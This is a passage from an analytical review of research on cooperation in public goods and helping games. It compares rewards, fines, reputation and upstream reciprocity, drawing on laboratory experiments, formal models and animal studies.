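| Second stage | Groups | Contributions from the first round to the last |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | Fell (*P* = 0.028) |
| Fines | 10 | No significant change (*P* = 0.18) |
| Rewards | 11 | Rose (*P* = 0.036) |
| Both | 11 | Rose (*P* = 0.033) |

Rewards sustained contributions as effectively as fines, and players used rewards more over time. A player who kept all 20 units instead of contributing them gained 12, so losing a reward from just one other player cancelled the gain.

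Players also earned more with rewards than with fines (*P* = 0.001), but much of the difference came from the design. If all four players rewarded one another, each gained 24 units a round from the rewards, twice the 12 units each gained from full contributions to the pool. Players earned about the same share of the maximum possible with rewards as with fines (*P* = 0.67). Rand and colleagues acknowledge that the higher earnings follow naturally from the design, and argue that if both methods sustain contributions, groups should prefer the one that also creates wealth.

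In the groups with both options, contributions were higher where players more often rewarded people who had contributed at least the average. Fining low contributors more often made no detectable difference (*P* = 0.69). The comparison covers only 11 groups, and groups with more cooperative members might both contribute and reward more.

Players in this experiment saw only their own dealings with each partner. The reward stage therefore worked without the public record of help that donors had in Hamburg. But this privacy also means that the experiment mixes two reasons to give. A player might reward someone for contributing to the pool, or for having rewarded her in the previous round.

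### Rewards that people can return

Stoop and his co-authors designed an experiment to separate these reasons. In their game, five students share something like a fishery. Each divides 13 units of effort between the shared activity and a private one, and each unit put into the shared one lowers the others' return from it, so holding back is the equivalent of contributing. The group does best if everyone puts in 6 units, but selfish players would put in 10.

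After 15 rounds without rewards, the students played another 15 with either one or two reward stages per round. In each stage, a player had 12 tokens to divide as she liked. Each token was worth 1 point if she kept it and 3 points to anyone she gave it to. With a second stage, players could return rewards in the same round.

Students gave away more than half their tokens from the start, and gave away more over time. But they put no less effort into the shared activity than before, whether there was one reward stage (*P* = 0.28) or two (*P* = 0.58). On average, they held back even less than selfish players would.

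In the first round with rewards, players gave slightly less to those who put in more effort than the others, by about a quarter of a token for each extra unit of effort. Effort had no detectable effect in any of the later rounds that Stoop and his co-authors analysed. Players responded instead to the tokens they had received. By the tenth round, each token received from a partner at the end of the previous round was associated with 0.94 tokens in return. Nearly half of these two-way exchanges lasted 10 to 15 rounds, and all but one player had at least one that lasted this long.

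The rewards were large enough to have worked. The paper's payoff figures imply efforts of about 7 and 12 units rather than 6 and 10, so either the payoffs or the efforts are probably misprinted. If 6 and 10 are right, a player who cut back from 10 to 6 while the others stayed at 10 lost only 2.4 points, less than the value of one token. Free riding was more tempting in a group where everyone held back, because it could bring a player about 18 points. But that is the value of only six tokens, and the other four players had 48 to give in each stage. The problem was therefore that players did not give selectively enough, whereas the villagers in Kamchatka were selective but gave too little.

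### What changes when players can't recognise one another

Stoop and colleagues also varied whether players met the same people again and could recognise them. Some groups stayed together with fixed labels, so players could respond to everything each person had done. Others stayed together, but the experimenters reshuffled the labels every round. These players could still reward restraint in the hope of more from the same people, but they couldn't easily return a favour from an earlier round. In the remaining sessions, players joined a new group every round, so they had little reason to encourage anyone's future restraint. All three versions had two reward stages, so a player could always return a reward within the round.

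| | Same group, fixed labels | Same group, reshuffled labels | New group every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could return favours from earlier rounds | Yes | Only by guessing who was who | No |
| Could encourage the same people to hold back in future | Yes | Yes | No |
| Divided tokens equally among the others in the first reward stage | 34% | 16% | 42% |
| Kept to one effort level for at least 12 of the 15 rounds | 32% | Almost 50% | 35% |
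| Share of these steady players who put in 10 units or more | 81% | 36% | 82% |

Groups with reshuffled labels gave only about half as many tokens as groups with fixed labels. Players could see everyone's effort in the current round either way, so reshuffling should have made no difference if they used rewards only to enforce restraint. Most of the giving therefore seems to have depended on knowing who would give something back.

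The groups with reshuffled labels also held back somewhat more, although the difference wasn't significant (*P* = 0.105). To explain this, Stoop and his co-authors suggest that players chose a distinctive effort level and kept to it so that their trading partners could recognise them. Players whose effort matched a level from the previous round did tend to receive more tokens. And when two steady players had different effort levels, the one who held back more didn't receive significantly more tokens from the other.

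That last test included only 20 pairs, so it could easily have missed a moderate preference. Other results in the same groups suggest that players did care somewhat about restraint. They often gave less to people with above-average effort, and among players who might have been signalling, those with lower effort tended to attract more tokens. These effects were small, but they fit the simpler explanation that people pay more attention to how someone treats the group when they have no private exchange with that person to protect.

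### Why two similar experiments disagree

In both Rand's and Stoop's experiments, players stayed with the same partners and a reward was worth three times its cost. The main difference, according to Stoop and his co-authors, is how easily a free rider could replace a lost partner. In Rand's experiment, a player could receive at most one reward from each of the other three, so she needed all of them to get the full benefit. In Stoop's, two players could give each other all 12 tokens and ignore everyone else. Someone who took too much from the shared activity therefore needed only one partner, who might also be taking too much.

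This is a plausible explanation, but the experiments differed in other ways too. The Dutch students had played 15 rounds without rewards before the exchanges began, so they had time to get used to taking too much. At Harvard, players could reward contributors from the first round, and they played for much longer. A direct test would vary only whether players could concentrate their rewards on one person.

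Averages over many experiments can't settle the matter because they combine designs that differ in such details. In their meta-analysis *Reward, punishment, and cooperation*, Balliet, Mulder and van Lange (2011) found that rewards and fines had more effect when they cost something to administer than when they were free. The latest meta-analysis, *Institutions and cooperation* by Jin, Spadaro and Balliet (2024), covers a wider subject, the structural features of social dilemmas.

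Research on fines shows more clearly how much the game's design can matter. *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games* (2026) describes 360 versions of the game with 7,100 participants. Depending on the version, the option to fine raised players' welfare by as much as 43% or lowered it by as much as 44%. Whether players could communicate mattered most. The experiment didn't test rewards, but the contrast between the Harvard and Dutch results suggests that the effect of rewards also varies a good deal.

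### Free riders who are good partners

The Dutch result matters for linked games because a second game deters free riding in the first only if people will give up a profitable exchange with a free rider. Suppose Ben never shovels the snow on their road, but he drives Anna's children to school on Tuesdays and she drives his on Thursdays. If she ends the arrangement because he doesn't shovel, she saves her Thursday trip but loses the Tuesday lift. She alone bears that loss, though every household on the road would benefit if Ben started shovelling.

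A donor in Milinski's helping game has no such exchange to lose, because the rules prevent repayment. In the Dutch experiment, a player who withheld a token saved 1 point but risked losing a token worth 3 points to her in every later stage. The rule against repayment therefore removes a strong reason to spare free riders. The Hamburg results may apply better to favours between people who rarely deal with each other than to favours between regular partners.

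Once the Dutch students had begun their exchanges, they were in much the same position as a lone Shunner among Reciprocators, the players in Panchanathan and Boyd's model who help but don't contribute. Any student who stopped exchanging with free riders would have lost good partners, with little prospect of changing the group's behaviour alone.

Pal and Hilbe reach a similar conclusion for rewards that also benefit the giver. Anyone who withholds such a reward as punishment loses that benefit, and a population in which everybody rewards everybody but nobody contributes can be stable. In their simulations, this outcome was rare when people were likely enough to know one another's policies in advance. Anna might then give up her Tuesday lift if her reputation for refusing free riders persuaded other neighbours to shovel.

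Exchanges between regular partners don't always protect free riders. In the experiments by Hauser and colleagues, visible contributions held steady even though neighbours could repay each other. Players had only one or two fixed partners in the other game, so a free rider couldn't replace neighbours who refused to cooperate with him.

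## Reputation combined with fines

In Fehr and Gächter's experiments, contributions rose to almost 100% once players could fine one another, but Sigmund notes that average income was usually lower than without fines. In the four-player game with a doubled pool, a fine costs the punisher €1 and the free rider €3. Each contribution is worth €1 to the group, so a fine benefits the group only if it leads to more than four further contributions. Refusing help is cheaper than fining, so one would expect players to stop using fines once they can refuse help instead.

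### A choice between two groups

Bettina Rockenbach and Milinski expected this too when they ran an experiment at the University of Erfurt, published in *Nature* in 2006. According to the Max Planck Society's *When reputation matters, punishment may be reduced to the extreme cases* (2006), students in groups of eight played 20 rounds of a public goods game, and before each round every player chose between two versions. One version let players earn a reputation that affected how much help they got, and the other also let them fine one another. In a comparison experiment, players chose between a version with only fines and one with neither fines nor reputation.

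In both experiments, 70% of players first chose the version without fines. Milinski suggested in MaxPlanckResearch that they may have wanted to avoid punishment. But over the rounds, more and more players moved to the version that combined reputation with fines.

Players who had both fines and the cheaper sanction, reputation, used fines about two thirds less than players who had only fines, and less and less as the game went on. They reserved fines mainly for the most persistent free riders, whom they fined more harshly. Contributions were higher than in any other version of the game.

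The effect of the remaining fines is harder to measure because players chose which version to play. If people who meant to free-ride avoided the version with fines, contributions there would have been higher even if nobody was ever fined. To isolate the effect of fines, experimenters would have to assign players to the versions at random. The move towards fines is still informative, because players could have relied on reputation alone but increasingly chose not to.

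### Why a model leaves little room for fines

*Indirect reciprocity provides only a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment* (Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak, 2009) reached a less favourable conclusion about fines. In its model of the helping game, donors can also fine the recipient, which costs the donor *α* and takes *β* from the recipient. Everyone shares the same opinion of each person, but a new opinion is wrong with probability *μ*.

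They examined all 64 ways of judging donors by what they did and to whom. Only two kinds of behaviour could sustain cooperation. Donors either help good people and refuse bad ones, or help good people and fine bad ones. If accuracy is *q* = 1 – 2*μ*, refusing is enough when

*q* > *c*/*b*.

Fines make a bad name cost *b* + *β* instead of *b*, so people have a reason to protect their names even when opinions are less reliable. The condition becomes

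*q* > *c*/(*b* + *β*) and *q* > *α*/(*b* + *β*).

But everyone means to behave well in such a population, so donors only fine people whom onlookers have misjudged. In *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability*, Murase (2024) gives the average income from one turn as donor and one as recipient as (1 – *μ*)(*b* – *c*) if donors refuse to help people with bad reputations. The income is *μ*(*α* + *β*) lower if donors fine them instead.

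The table applies these formulas to an example from Ohtsuki and colleagues, in which *b* = 2, *c* = 1, *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 2. A population where nobody helps earns 0.

| Share of opinions that are wrong | Income if donors refuse bad people | Income if donors fine bad people |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 26% | Not stable | 0.09 |
| 30% | Not stable | –0.05 |

Fines are the best stable option here only when between 25% and about 29% of opinions are wrong. If the fine is 2.5 instead of 2, this range disappears, because people with an undeserved bad reputation lose more.

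Ohtsuki and colleagues also simulated two groups, one that refused to help bad people and one that fined them. People could compare incomes and move between groups, and they quickly settled in the more efficient one, which is usually the one without fines. The students in Erfurt had a similar choice but moved to the group with fines. Ohtsuki and colleagues accept that the experiment isn't directly comparable with their model, but point out that its drop in fines agrees with their theory. They predicted that fines would be inefficient if donors could choose between helping, refusing and fining in every round.

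### What rewarders and punishers earn

Ule, Schram and colleagues (2009), in *Indirect Punishment and Generosity towards Strangers*, ran almost exactly this experiment. In each of 14 groups of ten people, members met at random as donors and recipients for 100 rounds. Donors saw the recipient's last three decisions and could pay 200 francs of laboratory money to give the recipient 250, pay 50 to fine the recipient, or do nothing. The fine took 250 francs from the recipient in eight groups and nothing in the other six, where it could only express disapproval.

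Donors mostly refused to help unhelpful people and rarely fined them. They chose a fine 3.4% of the time when it was harmful and 1.1% when it wasn't. Harmful fines didn't make people more helpful, since donors helped 61.2% of the time with them and 60.0% without (*P* = 0.95). Each harmful fine cost the two players 300 francs in total, whereas each act of help created 50. Even these few fines therefore cancelled about a third of the gains from helping, much as Ohtsuki and colleagues had predicted.

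But harmful fines changed who earned the most. Ule and colleagues sorted players by the rule that best described their decisions over the first 90 rounds. The table shows how many players followed each rule and their average income per round in francs.

| Player's rule | Harmless fines: players | Income | Harmful fines: players | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 5 | 23.7 | 8 | 6.2 |
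| Help only when one's own record is poor | 4 | 17.6 | 8 | 14.2 |
| Help people with a high image score | 26 | 14.3 | 30 | 14.8 |
| Help people in good standing | 13 | 11.3 | 13 | 13.8 |
| Help everyone | 4 | 4.8 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Help people in good standing, fine others | 0 | – | 6 | 6.4 |
| Help people with a high image score, fine others | 0 | – | 4 | –5.4 |

With harmless fines, selfish players did best, although donors were highly selective. Players were donors in about half the rounds, so these incomes imply that people who helped everyone received help about 84% of the time, and people who refused everyone about 19%. That is a gap of 65 percentage points. But help was so expensive that always giving it paid only if it raised a player's chance of receiving help by

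200/250 = 80 percentage points.

Harmful fines made up for most of the shortfall. When donors met a player who refused everyone, they fined that player 12.8% of the time, and a fine took as much from a recipient as help would have given. Fining therefore added almost 13 points to the incentive to help. Where help costs nearly as much as it is worth, refusing free riders may be too weak a sanction, and an occasional fine can make the sanction strong enough.

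The evidence for this reversal is suggestive at best. Players who rewarded others earned less than the two selfish types when fines were harmless (*P* = 0.044) and more when fines were harmful (*P* = 0.068). The comparison with harmless fines covers only five groups, and with so few groups an exact version of the test can't give a *P* below 0.06.

Ule and colleagues write that the extra fines fell almost entirely on the two selfish types. By their figures, however, these players received only about half of all harmful fines, so many of the others must have gone to people who often helped.

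The ten players who regularly imposed fines earned less than those who rewarded without fining. The cost of fining accounts for at most roughly half the gap, because even if these ten had imposed every harmful fine in the experiment, each would have paid only about 7 francs a round. They must also have given more help, received less or been fined themselves. If people imitate whoever earns most, punishers will disappear, and refusing everyone will become the most profitable rule again. This is the second-order free-rider problem, which the helping game was supposed to avoid.

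### Why players might still prefer a group with fines

Ohtsuki and colleagues' model compares populations in which everyone already follows the same rule, so a fine cannot reform anyone. In a real group, such as the students in Erfurt, some people free-ride on purpose, and a fine may change what they do for many rounds. With the stakes of the four-player example, a fine must lead to four further contributions to cover its cost to the group. A fine in round 3 of 20 could lead to as many as 17, but one in round 17 could lead to at most three. Fines therefore make most sense early on, and the threat of one may be enough later.

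Players also choose a group for their own benefit. Someone who joined the group with fines could enjoy the higher contributions and leave the fining to others. She couldn't do this in the model, because fines are stable there only if a donor gets a bad reputation for refusing to help a bad person without also fining them. The best option for a population that has to fine every offender may therefore not be the best for a player who can leave the fining to others.

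Once free riders persist, fines can also raise average income in theory. Sasaki and Uchida (2026), in *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection*, model people who help those with a good name, fine those with a bad one, and pass on any help they have just received. These people can coexist indefinitely with others who never help. Without fines, their share of the population settles at

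(*b* – 2*c*)/(*b* – *c*),

which is two thirds if help is worth four times its cost. Fines raise this share. They also raise average income if help is valuable enough compared with its cost and a fine hurts the recipient enough compared with what it costs to impose.

In this model, free riders also help keep the people who fine them from being replaced by people who help everybody. Someone who helps everybody gets a bad reputation when she helps a free rider, and can then be fined. Without free riders, nobody could tell her apart, and people like her could become common by chance, as contributing Reciprocators can among Shunners. But Sasaki and Uchida assume that onlookers condemn anyone who breaks any part of the rule and never make mistakes. Mistakes made fines so wasteful in the model by Ohtsuki and colleagues, so the two results don't really conflict.

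Podder, Righi and Pancotto (2021), in *Reputation and punishment sustain cooperation in the optional public goods game*, found a pattern closer to the one in Erfurt. In their simulations, 1,000 players in groups of five could contribute, free-ride or stay out of the game for a small fixed income. Anyone could fine anyone, so free riders could fine contributors, as some do in experiments. Without reputations or fines, players contributed about 20% of the time, and fines alone lowered that rate. Reputations alone raised it to about 40%, if free riding damaged a player's reputation more than staying out did.

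Reputations and fines together produced high contributions under most ways of judging people. Players also fined free riders much less and hardly ever fined contributors. There was no helping game, and players responded to their group's average reputation instead of rewarding individuals, so the result supports combining reputation with fines more than it supports the carrot mechanism.

### When free riders are hard to identify

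The case for fines is also stronger when free riders can hide what they do. Ohtsuki and colleagues assumed that onlookers are as likely to think badly of a good person as to think well of a bad one. Murase points out that people have reason to disguise a refusal as help, but not to disguise help as a refusal. He therefore added a probability *ξ* that onlookers recognise a refusal. If opinions are otherwise accurate, refusing to help bad people sustains cooperation when *ξb* > *c*, and fining them does so when *ξ*(*b* + *β*) > *c*, as long as a fine costs less than *b* + *β*.

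With *b* = 2, *c* = 1 and *β* = 2, onlookers must notice more than half of all refusals to sustain cooperation if donors only withhold help, but just over a quarter if donors impose fines. The fines reduce the population's payoff very little. People who escape notice keep a good reputation, so nobody fines them, and the risk of a heavy fine makes refusing unprofitable.

Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, compared several ways in which information can go wrong.

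| What goes wrong | Do fines help? |
|---|---|
| Onlookers miss a decision and keep their old opinion | Unnecessary |
| Nobody knows the recipient's reputation in some encounters | Yes |
| Onlookers mistake some refusals for help | Yes |
| Some people get a good or bad name at random | No |
| Some donors who mean to help fail to | No |

Fines help when free riders would otherwise go unpunished because information is missing, but they do harm when mistakes cause people who meant well to be fined. Donors should treat people whose reputation they don't know as good, and fine only those they know to be bad. Kim and Murase compare this to the presumption of innocence.

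Missed decisions do no harm. If onlookers see only half of a donor's decisions, each reputation lasts twice as long on average, so each decision they see matters twice as much. This holds only if people stay in the population long enough for their reputations to affect how others treat them, and if everyone agrees on each person's reputation.

Hidden free riding is unlikely to explain the choices in Erfurt, because players there had records of one another's contributions. Hidden free riding is a better argument for fines when contributions are hard to check, as with a promise not to fly.

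### What onlookers think of punishers

Whether fines can last also depends on how people judge those who impose them. A punisher might benefit if the person she fines treats her better afterwards, but *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* notes that this seldom happens in experiments. If it doesn't happen, she has to gain from her reputation, for instance because people see her as someone they shouldn't provoke.

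In *To qualify as a social partner, humans hide severe punishment*, Rockenbach and Milinski (2011) studied what people want others to know about them. Players displayed their high contributions but hid low contributions and severe punishment. Onlookers preferred high contributors as partners and seemed to ignore how much someone had punished. Players therefore paid to hide punishment that apparently didn't affect their chances of being chosen, which Rockenbach and Milinski call a further puzzle.

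Players may have feared a reaction that these onlookers didn't have. The Turkana, for example, condemned a warrior who punished a coward too harshly more than they condemned one who did nothing. In an experiment reported in *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection* (2022), people who had been punished were less likely to choose the punisher as a partner, but they have more reason to avoid the punisher than a bystander does.

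Other evidence is more favourable to punishers. Kim and Murase cite a 2015 study by Nichola Raihani and Redouan Bshary in which people rewarded third parties for punishing someone, but rewarded them more for helping. *Why we don't always punish* (2019) proposes that the value of a reputation for punishing depends on what people want from a partner. Someone who punishes a cheat may seem more likely to return money that others entrust to her, but not necessarily more generous, since punishment can also look like spite.

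None of this shows onlookers judging people as the model by Ohtsuki and colleagues requires, where those who only refuse to help a free rider lose their good name and those who fine him keep it. If onlookers care mainly about contributions, as they did in 2011, a player protects her reputation just as well by refusing as by fining. The fines that remained in Erfurt would then have depended on players who paid to impose them for other reasons, such as anger at the free riders or hope of changing their behaviour in later rounds.

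## Passing help on without looking at reputation

Refusing to help free riders and fining them both require people to know who contributed, but upstream reciprocity doesn't. Someone who follows this rule treats the next person as the last person treated her, so she needn't recognise anyone and has to remember only one encounter. If this rule could sustain contributions, it would avoid the problems of gossip, errors and disagreement that affect indirect reciprocity. But she can't aim a refusal at the person who deserves it. If Ben refuses Anna a lift, she refuses the next neighbour who asks her for one.

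### Chains that return to their start

A person who passes help on loses *c* and gains only if the help eventually comes back to her. In 1989, Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd studied the simplest case, a ring of *n* people who can each help only the next person along. Masuda restates their model in *Clustering in Large Networks Does Not Promote Upstream Reciprocity* (2011). Everyone starts by helping the next person. At each later step, people who have just received help pass it on. After each step, another follows with probability *w*.

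Suppose that Anna never helps, while everyone else follows the rule. The neighbour after her gets nothing and so gives nothing at the next step, and the gap moves round the ring one person at a time. Anna can receive *n* – 1 gifts before it reaches her. She gets

*b* × (1 – *w*^(*n*–1))/(1 – *w*)

on average, compared with (*b* – *c*)/(1 – *w*) if she had followed the rule. Passing help on therefore pays when

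*w*^(*n*–1) > *c*/*b*.

The left side is the chance that a gift gets all the way round. With two people, the condition becomes *w* > *c*/*b*, the usual condition for direct reciprocity. Each additional person adds another point where the chain can break.

Most small groups aren't rings. Pfeiffer and colleagues (2005), in *Evolution of cooperation by generalized reciprocity*, found that cooperation can evolve in small groups whose members consider only their last encounter, even if it was with someone else. The reasoning for the ring gives a rough idea of how small such a group has to be. If each gift goes to a random member, a chain that continues has a 1 in *n* – 1 chance of returning to Anna at each step. The chance that it ever returns is

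*w*/(*n* – 1 – *w*(*n* – 2)).

The table gives both chances for *w* = 0.95.

| People in the group | Gift returns in a ring | Gift returns if people meet at random |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 95% |
| 3 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 81% | 83% |
| 10 | 63% | 68% |
| 20 | 38% | 50% |
| 50 | 8% | 28% |

With the stakes used in the Hamburg helping game, the chance must exceed 62.5%. This limits a ring to 10 members and a randomly mixing group to 12, even if everyone else follows the rule.

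Real social networks are large but contain many triangles, in which two of a person's friends also know each other. Masuda calculated the conditions for sustaining cooperation in several kinds of network and found that triangles make very little difference, even though they give help a short route back to the giver. People in his model divide what they pass on among all their contacts, so only a small part of it returns that way. Those with the fewest contacts are the first to gain by stopping, since they interrupt only a small flow of help. Once one person stops, others have reason to stop too, until nobody gives anything.

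### Why the rule needs another mechanism

In a large population that mixes at random, help rarely returns to the person who gave it. Martin Nowak and Sébastien Roch concluded in 2007 that upstream reciprocity doesn't evolve there on its own, but can evolve alongside direct reciprocity or among people who deal mainly with their neighbours. In a simplified version with direct reciprocity, recipients help the giver in return with probability *r*, so the giver gains on average when *r* × *b* > *c*. This holds whether Anna gives unprompted or because someone has just helped her. Gratitude leads to more gifts, and direct reciprocity makes them worthwhile for the giver. In other theorists' models, cooperation arises when people can move between groups, or when cooperative people meet one another more often than they would by chance.

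Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2024), in *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity*, are more pessimistic. In their model, two members of a population meet at random, and each decides whether to help the other. Players can base the decision on how this partner treated them, on how the partner treated others, or on how they were last treated, no matter by whom.

Upstream reciprocity can be stable in this model, but only if people copy what happened to them very closely. Being helped has to make them much more likely to help next time than being refused does. When the same people keep meeting almost indefinitely, the gap between the two probabilities must exceed

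(*n* – 1) × *c*/(*b* + (*n* – 2) × *c*).

If help is worth five times its cost, this gives the following figures.

| People in the population | Gap needed for upstream reciprocity | Gap needed for direct reciprocity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33 points | 20 points |
| 5 | 50 points | 20 points |
| 10 | 69 points | 20 points |
| 50 | 92 points | 20 points |

A refusal to help passes through many people before it affects the person who started it, and anyone who forgives it on the way may end the chain. In a population of 50, cooperation can therefore last only if people almost never forgive. But without forgiveness, an accidental refusal leads to further refusals, as it does under simple image scoring.

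Pal and colleagues also simulated populations of 50 in which players imitated those who earned more. They first allowed only one kind of reciprocity at a time.

| Kind of reciprocity allowed | Cooperation with few encounters | Cooperation with many encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 13% | 96% |
| Indirect | 63% | 78% |
| Upstream | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

When players could choose among all three and new strategies were rare, upstream reciprocity often reduced cooperation. In a population that cooperates through direct reciprocity, people who pass help on behave and earn the same as everyone else. They can therefore become common by chance, as contributing Reciprocators can among Shunners, and defectors then exploit them. When players tried new strategies fairly often, direct reciprocity prevailed and cooperation was high.

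This contradicts Nowak and Roch's conclusion that direct reciprocity promotes upstream reciprocity. Pal and colleagues attribute the difference to how direct reciprocity works in the two models. In Nowak and Roch's model, a person repays help directly only after receiving it, which works like a reward for the giver. In the newer model, players must choose between responding to a particular partner and responding to their general experience, so the two rules compete. Both treatments seem reasonable, since people can feel grateful in general and still remember who helped them. In both models, passing help on can't sustain itself in a large population.

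### Rats, dogs and starlings

We might expect animals to use such an undemanding rule. Rutte and Taborsky tested 19 female rats, each of which could pull a stick to bring an oat flake within another rat's reach but not her own. Each rat met partners who pulled for her on five days and partners who didn't on another five. After each session without help, the experimenters gave her as many flakes as she got from helpful partners. The day after each five-day series, she could pull for a stranger.

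The rats pulled 0.86 times a minute after receiving help and 0.71 times after receiving none (*P* = 0.014). When alone in the cage they pulled 0.29 times a minute, so they evidently responded to having a partner. But they still pulled about five sixths as often after receiving no help as after receiving it, which is far from the close copying that the models require.

In a follow-up, the rats were 51% more likely to help a rat that had helped them than to help a stranger after other rats had helped them. According to *The social life of Norway rats (Rattus norvegicus)*, only female wild-derived rats follow the upstream rule. Kettler, Schweinfurth and Taborsky (2021), in *Rats show direct reciprocity when interacting with multiple partners*, found that rats did not fall back on this rule when they had several partners to keep track of. Each rat met four partners on four successive days and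 then had a chance to feed one of them. The rats closely matched the amount of help that partner had given.

Results for other species differ. In *Working dogs cooperate among one another by generalised reciprocity*, 11 dogs pulled more often after receiving help, whether they pulled for the dog that had helped them (*P* = 0.008) or for another (*P* = 0.027). The experiment found no difference between the two cases, though with so few dogs it could easily have missed one. Superb starlings, which help feed one another's young, seem to take more account of which bird helped them. *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird* (2025) compares the help a bird had received from a particular group member with the total it had received from the group. Help from that member clearly predicted the help the bird gave it in return (coefficient 1.20, 95% interval 0.71 to 1.69),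 whereas the total had no clear effect (0.20, –0.20 to 0.59).

### Gratitude and reputation in the same experiment

People pass help on too, though not reliably. Rutte and Taborsky cite an experiment in which people who had just found a coin in a public telephone were more likely to help a stranger pick up dropped papers. But in *How Does the Effort Spent to Hold a Door Affect Verbal Thanks*, people who saw someone go to more trouble to hold a door for them thanked that person more often but were no more willing to fill in a survey for somebody else. People also pass on bad treatment, as the title of *Individuals reciprocate negative actions revealing negative upstream reciprocity* (2023) indicates. *Greater effects of mutual cooperation and defection on subsequent cooperation* (2020) reports that past cooperation affected players' next choice more when they faced the same partner than when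 they faced a new one.

Melamed, Simpson and Abernathy (2020), in *The robustness of reciprocity*, compared gratitude with respect for a good record in an online experiment with 709 people. Each participant made six decisions. In each, she had ten tokens and could give any number to another person, who would receive double. Before deciding, she might learn how much others had given her, how much the recipient had given others, or that somebody would see her decision and could reward it. The researchers combined these conditions in 81 ways. The other people were fictitious and their gifts random, so the amounts a participant saw didn't depend on how generous her group was.

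| What the participant knew | Effect on her gift, in tokens |
|---|---|
| Others had given her one more token | +0.13 |
| The recipient had given others one more token | +0.18 |
| One onlooker could reward her | +0.41 |
| Two onlookers could reward her | +0.52 |
| The recipient could repay her | +0.51 |

Participants passed help on and also rewarded people who had helped others. The total they had received affected their giving, but the number of people it came from did not. Gratitude still affected their giving when they could see the recipient's record, but less strongly. The record made no difference when the recipient had already given something to the participant. This fits the earlier finding that people stop relying on a partner's reputation once they know how that partner treats them.

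The first two effects look similar in size, but the original giver gains much more from donors who know her record than from people who pass help on. Suppose that Anna gives away one token. A donor who sees this gives her 0.18 tokens more, which double to 0.36, so about three such donors would cover her cost. If people only pass help on, Anna gains most when the chain back to her is short. In a ring of three, Ben gives Clara 0.13 tokens more because of Anna's gift, and Clara gives Anna 0.13 × 0.13, or 0.017 tokens more, which double to 0.034. That is less than a tenth of what Anna would get from a single donor who knew her record. The calculation assumes that real partners would respond as participants did to fictitious ones.

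Gratitude may still be effective at starting chains of giving. Melamed and colleagues report that Simpson and colleagues, in *Roots of reciprocity*, found upstream reciprocity more likely than concern for reputation to set off these chains, and that each persisted when the other was present.

Baker and Bulkley (2014), in *Paying it forward versus rewarding reputation*, compared the two by recording who helped whom among members of two groups in an organisation for three months. The effect of reputation was strongest in the short term and then faded, while passing help on had a stronger and more lasting effect. Yakowicz (2014), in *How Paying It Forward Can Help Your Company*, adds that the participants were MBA students and that their first acts of help were a required assignment.

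This seems to reverse the ranking in the online experiment, but the two studies measured different things. Online participants saw the recipient's record when they decided, whereas students had to remember over weeks who had been helpful, and may have forgotten. The students' data are also harder to interpret because help was not assigned at random. Active students probably both received and gave more help, which would look like gratitude even if they felt none.

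People in experiments pass help on, although the models predict that this behaviour shouldn't last. Pal and colleagues suggest that the habit arose for reasons other than material gain. They cite a neurological study that linked passing help on to empathy, and rewarding people for their reputation to more self-centred thinking.

### Could gratitude reward contributors?

A contribution to a public pool helps everyone in the group, so it might make them all more inclined to help the next person they meet. But a donor who helps out of gratitude doesn't check whether the recipient contributed, so free riders get the same help as contributors and the incentive to contribute disappears.

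The exception is a small group that plays both games together, because a contributor's own donor will be someone who benefited from her contribution. The Hamburg groups had six members. Suppose each donor had helped with a probability equal to the share of the other five who had just contributed. By contributing, Anna would have raised every other player's probability of helping, including her own donor's, by 20 percentage points. That increase would have been worth 0.80 marks to her, less than half the 1.67 marks that contributing cost. She would have had to recover the rest in later rounds, as the extra help made people more willing to contribute and help again.

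Even in this favourable case, free riders would do nearly as well as contributors in the helping game. In a group with one free rider, the contributors would get help 84% of the time and the free rider 80%. The effect of Anna's contribution also shrinks as the group grows. With 39 players, the average in Hauser's experiment with smaller groups, it would raise her donor's willingness to help by less than 3 points.

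When donors come from outside the group, even this small incentive disappears. Gratitude for help received therefore can't explain why donors favoured students who had given to UNICEF or to another group's pool. It also can't explain why players with two names contributed more under the name donors would see, since a contribution under either name should have made the others equally grateful.

Gratitude can also weaken the reward for contributing if donors help anybody when they have just received help themselves, and otherwise help only contributors. Pal and colleagues discuss a rule of this kind by Sasaki and others, in which a donor who hasn't just received help goes by the recipient's reputation. With such donors, a contributor's advantage over a free rider equals the share of donors who have not just received help, so free-riding becomes safer as more donors receive help. If nine donors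 in ten have just received help, the advantage is only 10 points, compared with the 42 that a contribution in Hamburg needed to pay for itself within one round.

The exception probably matters most on a road like Anna's, if it has only five or six households that depend on one another for years. A neighbour who shovels puts the others in a good mood, and some of their goodwill may well come back to her. But in a group that small, everyone also knows who shovelled and can repay her directly, so she needs that goodwill less than she would in a larger group.

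### One name for two processes

Baker and Bulkley describe passing help on and rewarding reputation as two mechanisms of generalised reciprocity. The shared name works for describing who repays whom, since a third party completes the exchange in both cases, but it is misleading for explaining why anyone contributes. Rats help strangers after receiving help, for example, but this is no evidence that people reward contributors.

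The two processes also call for different measures. An organisation that wants members to reward contributors has to make contributions visible and keep reminding people of them, especially if reputations fade as quickly as they did among the MBA students. Publishing records does little for gratitude, and in the online experiment it weakened people's tendency to pass help on. Gratitude depends on people receiving help, which an organisation can arrange without recording who gave it.
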